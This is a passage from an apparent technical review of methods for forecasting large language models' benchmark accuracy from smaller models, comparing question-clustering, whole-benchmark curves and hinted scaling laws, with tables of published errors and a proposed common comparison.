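3. Extrapolate both polynomials and average them. The middle third gets no curve because its scores should lie between the other two.
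4. Convert the average to accuracy with a straight line fitted to the same models, and shift the result so that it matches their average accuracy.

Wu and Lo predict accuracy on MMLU and on two smaller question sets, one on arithmetic and one in Persian. On MMLU, their curve turned upward roughly when the real scores did, while an ordinary S-shaped fit missed the rise. On arithmetic, the S-shaped fit was decent but missed the acceleration. They plot these results but give no table of errors, so readers can't tell whether a typical miss was 2 points or 10.

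The opposing trends depend partly on how answers are scored. When Wu and Lo used the correct option's raw probability, without dividing by the total for the listed options, scores no longer got worse at any stage on the arithmetic and Persian questions. When they used accuracy, scores for the hard groups fell and then stayed near zero, with no clear recovery.

Sorting questions into easy and hard may also create part of the pattern. Small models that are mostly guessing can share a bias, such as favoring one position in the list of options. Questions where this bias favors the right answer will count as easy, and the rest as hard. As larger models lose the bias, scores on the easy questions fall and scores on the hard ones rise, even if no model has learned anything about the subject. For example, one of Wu and Lo's easy questions is about what people make from cacao seeds. A Pythia model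 with 160 million parameters gave "chocolate" a probability of 71%, while one with 1 billion gave it 32%, not far above the 25% of a blind guess.

### A cutoff chosen with hindsight

Slice-and-Sandwich requires knowing where the takeoff begins, because that point determines which models go into the fit and how hard each question is rated. Wu and Lo chose it by looking at the accuracy of all 56 models. They set it at about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs for MMLU, $6 \times 10^{22}$ for arithmetic and $2 \times 10^{23}$ for the Persian questions. A real forecaster would have only the flat part of the plot and could not tell whether the rise would come with the next model or only after a hundredfold increase in compute.

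Wu and Lo tried other cutoffs, and most gave similar curves. The exception was MMLU, where the degree-5 fit failed at a cutoff of $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, only about a third lower than the original. A degree-3 fit still worked there, but on the Persian questions it was too flat at every cutoff. Neither degree worked in every case, and a forecaster would not have known in advance which to use. Wu and Lo leave to future research how early the method can work.

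The choice of curve shapes also relied on hindsight. Wu and Lo say they chose odd degrees for easy questions and even degrees for hard ones because they had seen both groups improve after the takeoff. A parabola that opens upward must eventually rise, whatever the benchmark. A simpler variant uses only the hard third's parabola, moved up to meet the average score. It beat the S-shaped fit on MMLU and the Persian questions but lost on arithmetic. To find out whether the method detects a coming rise or merely assumes one, someone would have to run it on benchmarks that stayed flat and count how often it wrongly predicts a rise.

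### How polynomials behave beyond the data

High-degree polynomials extrapolate badly because small differences between them within the range of the data can become very large outside it. Suppose two polynomials differ by no more than 0.01 anywhere between the compute of Pythia's 70-million-parameter model and the MMLU cutoff. The next table shows the largest possible gap between them beyond the cutoff, calculated exactly using Chebyshev polynomials. The score itself only runs from −1 to 0.

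| Degree | Largest gap at twice the cutoff's compute | Largest gap at ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 25 |

Scatter among 56 models from different families could easily hide a difference of 0.01. The parabola for hard questions is therefore fairly reliable, but the data barely constrain the degree-5 curve for easy questions at ten times the compute. Actual errors will usually be smaller than the worst case. Even so, Wu and Lo's checks also found that degree-7 polynomials forecast the easy questions badly, and that degrees 4 and 6 forecast the hard ones badly.

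They argue that averaging helps because the easy curve tends to come out too high and the hard curve too low. This worked on their benchmarks, but the two errors need not be the same size. COD's curve avoids the problem by staying between a floor and a ceiling, although it can still level off in the wrong place.

### Ranking questions or comparing their trajectories

OpenAI and Wu and Lo sorted questions by how well the smaller models did overall. COD compares the whole list of pass rates. The difference matters for questions like these two, measured on four models:

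$$(0.1,\ 0.2,\ 0.3,\ 0.4) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (0.4,\ 0.3,\ 0.2,\ 0.1).$$

Both questions average 0.25, so they rank as equally hard and fall in the same group, where their trends cancel out. Their difficulty vectors are 0.45 apart, too far for either question to belong to a COD cluster centered on the other.

Ranking questions by difficulty loses no information if all questions follow the same curve and differ only in when it starts to climb. The simplest form of item response theory makes this assumption, giving each question a difficulty but no discrimination parameter. A ranking also uses an average over many models, which is less noisy than any single pass rate, and the models can come from different families, as Wu and Lo's did.

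Nobody seems to have compared ranking with COD's approach on the same models. The closest evidence is a test in which Xu and colleagues applied five clustering algorithms to the same difficulty vectors. The benefit depended heavily on how the algorithm formed the groups. The average final error was 1.55 points with their modified MeanShift, 2.51 with the ordinary version, 2.82 with K-means that limited cluster size and distance, 3.06 with plain K-means and about 3.4 with DBSCAN. Fitting a single exponential curve to each benchmark gave an error of 3.10, so plain K-means barely improved on it.

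### Questions that no small model solves

The methods handle zero-pass questions differently. OpenAI left out the hardest problems, and COD leaves zero-pass questions to its final mapping. Hu and colleagues drew more samples and then fell back on answer loss. Wu and Lo mostly avoid the problem because a model gives every listed option some probability, but this works only for multiple choice. On a word-unscrambling test, they found no continuous score that converted reliably into exact answers.

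A newer approach makes the questions easier. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave small models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence their choice of each token. They measured accuracy at many levels of help, $H$, and fitted all the results with one formula:

$$\max\bigl(F,\ L + (A - L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

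$F$ is a floor, $L$ and $A$ are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve, and the $\beta$s set its position and steepness. Setting $H = 0$ gives the forecast for the original benchmark. More help has much the same effect as more compute, so small models' results with hints help predict larger models' results without hints.

Using models trained with at most $10^{20}$ FLOPs, they forecast the GSM8K score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute to within 3 points. The actual score was 25.9%, and the forecast from an S-shaped curve without hints was 13 points too low. Across all their model families and benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, since a curve fitted to scores near zero can produce almost any forecast. In one case, the curve without hints forecast nearly 100% for a model that scored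 12%.

Forecasting with hints requires a worked solution for every question in the benchmark, and the GSM8K result relied on repeated training runs. The average error over nine forecasts was 3.3 points with up to three runs at each level of compute, and 10.2 points with one run. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast each benchmark as a whole. A developer could instead give hints only on COD's zero-pass questions and cluster the results, which might replace the guess about those questions that is now built into COD's mapping.

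### How much data each method needs

| Method | Models behind the forecast | Measurement of each question | Target's compute, relative to the largest model in the fit | Published error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's buckets | A private series | Repeated attempts, number not given | At least 1,000 times | No figures |
| PassUntil | 6, trained the same way | Up to 10,000 or 100,000 attempts | 2.5 times | 0.05% to 19% of the score |
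| Slice-and-Sandwich | Public models below the cutoff | Option probabilities | Varies | Plots only |
| Item response scaling laws | Roughly 1,300 checkpoints for calibration | Option probabilities | Varies | Accuracy of rankings only |
| COD | 8, trained the same way | 300 attempts over three checkpoints | 27 times | 1.55 points on average |

Slice-and-Sandwich takes an outsider the least compute of these methods, because it needs no training and reads each option's probability directly. Wu and Lo ran each benchmark in a few hours to a few days on two graphics cards. However, the public models it relies on differ in training text as well as compute, so a curve fitted through them mixes the two effects. PassUntil and COD avoid this by training every model the same way, but most people without a large computing budget can't use them.

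## Evidence from methods that do not split the benchmark

Clustering adds sampling, settings and a conversion step to a forecast, so it is worth using only if it is more accurate than a single curve fitted to the whole benchmark. In Xu and colleagues' main test, the best single curve had twice the average error of COD, their clustering method. Other groups have had more success with a single curve, but they tested different models and benchmarks.

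### Apple's curve for whole benchmarks

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple posted *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* in December 2025 and published it at ICLR in 2026. They ran 130 training experiments on models of up to 17 billion parameters. In the main series, every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so each level of compute corresponds to one model size, as in COD. They fitted

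$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where $Q$ is accuracy on the whole benchmark, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants for that benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero:

$$Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{random}}}{1 - Q_{\text{random}}}.$$

They estimated $Q_{\text{random}}$ by training ten tiny models and averaging their scores. Undoing the rescaling gives

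$$Q = Q_{\text{random}} + (1 - Q_{\text{random}})\,e^{-AC^{-\alpha}},$$

which is COD's curve with its ceiling fixed at 100% ($c = 0$). Apple therefore fitted to whole benchmarks almost the same curve that COD fits to each cluster.

The fit used only runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing, because lower scores vary more and distort the fit. Taking logarithms magnifies this variation. A rise from 1% to 2% changes $-\log Q$ by 0.69, while a rise from 50% to 51% changes it by 0.02. COD handles missing trends by dropping questions, while Apple drops models.

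Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve to runs of $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, then forecast runs with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest. They did the same with BNSL, using one break. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Type of answer | Apple's curve | BNSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | Multiple choice | 1.86 | 5.55 |
| ARC Challenge | Multiple choice | 0.68 | 1.55 |
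| SciQ | Multiple choice | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| PIQA | Multiple choice | 1.51 | 0.87 |
| HellaSwag | Multiple choice | 2.98 | 1.73 |
| WinoGrande | Multiple choice | 1.19 | 3.63 |
| WebQS | Short answer | 1.66 | 0.33 |
| TriviaQA | Short answer | 2.59 | 4.24 |
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 2.58 | 0.43 |
| GSM8K | Worked solution | 5.59 | 8.07 |
| HumanEval | Program | 1.71 | 2.93 |
| LBPP | Program | 1.54 | 0.66 |
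| Mean | | 2.03 | 2.54 |

Each curve is more accurate on six benchmarks, but Apple's has fewer large errors. Its average error is 1.5 points on the multiple-choice tests and 2.6 on the rest. That is surprising, because the multiple-choice tests are scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives each option, a method that Xu and colleagues avoided. The theoretical objection to this method still holds, but using it did little to worsen the forecasts over this range of compute.

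The direct curve's average error was 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for the two-step methods, which forecast loss first. The paper's averages also show that the two-step curves fitted the small models worse, although the paper says they often fitted them better. They typically missed the scores they were fitted to by about 2 points, and the direct curves by about 1, so a poor initial fit probably explains part of the gap.

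A second formula covers models that train on more or less text for their size:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Its average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which included all the models trained on 160 tokens per parameter. COD's curve depends only on compute, so it offers no such adjustment.

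These results suggest that the questions in many benchmarks are spread evenly enough in difficulty for their average to rise smoothly. But Krajewski and colleagues note that a benchmark's curve depends on its mix of questions, and that some mixes can produce steps or reversals. They suggest dividing benchmarks by hidden difficulty to find out when the trend will be predictable, which is close to what COD does.

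### Why Apple's errors and COD's cannot be ranked

Apple's average error of 2.03 points is higher than COD's 1.55, but the two tests had little in common.

| | Apple's curve | COD's main test |
|---|---|---|
| Largest extrapolation in compute | 6.7 times | 27 times |
| Benchmarks | 12 | 8 |
| Models forecast | Several, with errors averaged | One |
| Left out of the fit | Runs less than 5 points above guessing | Questions without a usable trend |
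| Help from an existing large model | None | Qwen2-72B's scores |

Only GSM8K and TriviaQA appear in both evaluations. ByteDance's COD had errors of 2.68 and 1.97 points on them, lower than Apple's 5.59 and 2.59, although COD extrapolated further. However, the models were at different points on the scaling curve. Apple's absolute and relative errors on GSM8K imply that its held-out models scored about 58%, while COD's target model scored 89%. For the same $\alpha$, a curve of this shape is about three times as steep at 58% as at 89%. Misjudging the compute needed to reach a given score by the same factor would therefore produce an error about three times as large in Apple's forecast.

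The exponential baseline in COD's main test gives better evidence about clustering because it used the same models as COD. However, the comparison does not separate the effect of clustering from that of the anchor, and COD's lead was much smaller without the anchor. Applying Apple's rule of dropping near-chance runs to the baseline might have narrowed the gap further, unless the baseline already used such a rule.

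### How often benchmark trends are regular

Lourie and colleagues' results are much less encouraging than Apple's. The 18 tests they called predictable were only 39% of the total. They plotted accuracy against validation loss, which is loss on text kept out of training, and sorted the plots by eye. They called a test predictable if accuracy rose with little scatter around the trend, and noisy if it rose with a lot of scatter. The rest showed the irregular patterns described earlier, such as falls, reversals and sudden jumps.

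They gave no numerical cutoffs, arguing that researchers could disagree about those as well. Someone else might therefore count 15 or 22 predictable tests. The 39% figure also measures only how regular the plots looked. Nobody forecast a larger model's score and checked it, so the figure is not an estimate of how often Apple's curve or COD would work.

The researchers then checked whether a regular trend holds when the setup changes. They compared models from two studies that shared ten tests and some of the same training text. Trends on three of the tests differed clearly between the studies. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one study and rose cleanly in the other. MMLU scores rose in both, but with a different shape and amount of scatter. BoolQ scores showed no apparent trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, but a trend was visible in the other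 study, which covered a wider range.

The two studies differed in model architecture, prompts, the number of solved examples and, on CommonsenseQA, the number of answer options. A developer could easily change any of these without expecting the shape of a curve to change. Lourie and colleagues left another shared test, SIQA, out of their analysis because one study's evaluation software had used an incorrect answer key.

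Changing the validation text could reverse which training text looked better. On the reading test CoQA, models trained on a collection called RedPajama did better than models trained on web text called C4 when the two had equal loss on C4, but worse when they had equal loss on computer code. This problem affects forecasts that use validation loss, but not COD or Apple's curve, which both start from compute.

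Training text matters for every method, though. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second series of models on C4 alone, their formula still fitted eight benchmarks well, but the models scored no better than chance on mathematics and programming. On GSM8K, Apple's held-out models scored about 58% with at most $4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs. The largest model in Delphi, an open series from the Marin project, scored 25.9% on a sample of the benchmark with $10^{23}$ FLOPs. A tenth of Apple's training text came from a collection of mathematical reasoning, which probably explains much of the gap.

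COD's results therefore show that its eight benchmarks were predictable in ByteDance's setup, but another developer's models could produce different curves on the same questions. Lourie and colleagues advise developers to check for a regular trend in their own setup before relying on a forecast.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a more flexible curve instead of splitting the benchmark. It argues that the usual S-shaped function from loss to accuracy is too rigid to follow many real trends, and replaces it with a neural network. The network could help predict trends with unusual shapes, but it has to learn those shapes from other models' histories, so it would probably predict poorly for a new training recipe whose trends resemble none of them.

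### Measuring questions that small models fail

Apple's curve needs some models that score above chance, and COD needs some correct answers to each question it clusters. Neither method provides direct evidence about questions that every small model fails. Van Adrichem and colleagues obtained some evidence about such questions using hints.

They tried three kinds, each with an adjustable level of help, $H$:

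- *Truncation* shows the model the first part of a worked solution. At $H = 0.4$, it sees the first 40%.
- *Masking* shows the whole solution with random words hidden. At $H = 0.4$, it leaves 40% of the words visible.
- *Logit mixing* lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token. It adds $H$ times the teacher's scores for the possible next tokens to the small model's own scores, then samples from the result.

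The solutions leave out the final answer, so a model can't copy it. Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, even for models that scored near zero without help. With half the words of a solution visible, every Delphi model from $9 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs upward scored above 7% on GSM8K, whereas without hints, scores stayed near zero until $10^{22}$ FLOPs.

The joint curve in compute and hint level, given in the previous section, assumes that help and compute substitute for each other at a constant rate. An invented example shows how that produces a forecast. Suppose accuracy is

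$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2\log_{10} C + 6H - 47)}}.$$

Raising compute tenfold adds 2 to the expression in parentheses, and so does raising $H$ by one third. The curve gives these accuracies:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | No hint (%) | $H = 0.5$ (%) | $H = 1$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ | 0.1 | 2 | 27 |
| $10^{21}$ | 0.7 | 12 | 73 |
| $10^{22}$ | 5 | 50 | 95 |
| $10^{23}$ | 27 | 88 | 99 |

A developer with only the first two models would learn almost nothing from the scores without hints. The scores with hints show both how fast accuracy rises with compute and how much a hint helps. Combining these two estimates gives the forecast of 27% for the largest model without hints.

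In the real GSM8K test, hints brought the forecast to within 3 points of the largest Delphi model's score. Without hints, the S-shaped curve was still 12 points too low, even when the fit included models up to $10^{22}$ FLOPs.

The fall in median error from 21 points to 4.3 applies mainly to benchmarks that are very hard for the small models. The main tests left out cases in which every model in a family already scored above zero, which is where COD and Apple's curve work best. Most of the families also consisted of finished public models that differ in more than size. Only Delphi was built from one recipe for scaling experiments.

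Forecasting loss first did not solve the problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast each Delphi model's loss on the worked solutions and then converted it to accuracy. This predicted a score near zero for the largest model and missed by 16 to 24 points, because the small models used to fit the conversion all scored near zero. Adding eleven stronger public models fixed the conversion, but the largest Delphi model lies near the steepest part of the conversion curve, where a small error in the forecast loss becomes a large error in accuracy.

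### What hints add, and what they require

COD infers the contribution of zero-pass questions from accuracy on other questions, whereas hinting tests the small models on those questions directly. If two models score zero on a question but one succeeds more often when shown half the solution, hinting reveals a difference that COD's difficulty vectors do not capture.

Not every kind of help does this. Suppose a program simply hands the model the right answer with probability $H$. Accuracy becomes

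$$H + (1 - H) \times \text{accuracy without help},$$

so all models that score zero without help get exactly the same score at every hint level. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that hints of this kind cannot improve the best possible forecast. A useful hint has to help some failing models more than others.

They also tried counting a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, much like PassUntil. This generally beat the curve without hints but did worse than showing partial solutions.

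Using hints assumes that a model's ability to follow a half-finished solution is informative about its ability to find one, though these are different skills. On Delphi, when extrapolating more than tenfold, masking alone gave forecasts well below the true scores and truncation alone gave forecasts well above them. Their average did well partly because the errors canceled. Many of the weaker models could not use the text at all. Below $10^{22}$ FLOPs, no model scored above 12% under truncation, even when shown the complete solution.

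Logit mixing worked better for those models and produced the 3-point result. It needs a teacher with the same vocabulary as the small models, and access to the token scores of both the teacher and the small model. The teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the worked solution in its prompt.

The method is also limited by its need for solutions. GSM8K includes them, but the researchers had to use leading AI models to generate them for AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions on many subjects. They kept only solutions that reached the right answer. After further exclusions, such as questions with images, 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam remained. The forecast covers only those 176 questions, which leaves the same gap that COD tries to close with its mapping. For a benchmark that no existing model can solve, people would have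 to write the solutions.

### A common comparison

No published study has run these methods on one public set of per-question results with the same held-out models. A fair comparison could work like this:

1. Choose a series of models trained with one recipe, and hold out several large ones, at roughly 7, 27 and 1,000 times the compute of the largest model in the fit.
2. Choose the benchmarks in advance, including some that the small models nearly all fail.
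3. Record every attempt at every question, with the same prompts and scoring for all methods.
4. Give each method the same sampling budget, and report results with and without extra help such as an anchor model or worked solutions.
5. Register the forecasts before testing the held-out models, and score each one on the whole benchmark.

The fifth step matters because each method excludes something, and a method should not get a lower average error by leaving out a difficult benchmark.

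Fitting the same formula to the whole benchmark, to COD's clusters, and to random groups of the same sizes would isolate the value of clustering. Apple's curve would suit this test well because it is so close to COD's. If random groups produced forecasts as accurate as the clusters did, COD's advantage would have to come from its other steps, such as selecting questions or using an anchor.

Existing releases supply only part of the data COD needs. Apple describes its release as a complete set of pretraining losses and evaluation results. Benchmark scores are enough to refit whole-benchmark curves, but COD requires repeated attempts at each question, which outsiders could not collect without access to the models.

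Delphi comes closer because its models are public. marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of them, lists models from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOPs, checkpoints from during training, and the data behind each plot. It does not list per-question results, but anyone could generate them using little compute compared with training. For a 10-billion-parameter model, sampling 300 answers of 200 tokens to each of 20,000 questions would take about $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, or roughly 0.24% of the compute in a $10^{22}$-FLOP training run.

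Van Adrichem and colleagues have already done some of this sampling. They drew 64 answers without hints to each of 256 GSM8K problems from every Delphi training run they used, with three runs at each level of compute below the largest. If their published data include the individual attempts, someone could calculate difficulty vectors from them. Averaging over the three runs could also replace COD's averaging over neighboring checkpoints, which suits Delphi badly because Delphi's learning rate falls to zero over the last fifth of training.

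GSM8K would be a poor test of COD on the Delphi models because all those below $10^{22}$ FLOPs score between 0.5% and 2%, which leaves very little to cluster. marin-community reports that accuracy on its evaluation suite generally stays near chance below about $10^{21}$ FLOPs, so easier benchmarks would also offer few useful small models. Delphi's largest model also used less compute than the 12-billion-parameter model that ByteDance counted among its small ones. A comparison on Delphi could show which method works best for weak models, but testing COD at the scale of its main result would require a public series of models that extends well beyond $10^{23}$ FLOPs.
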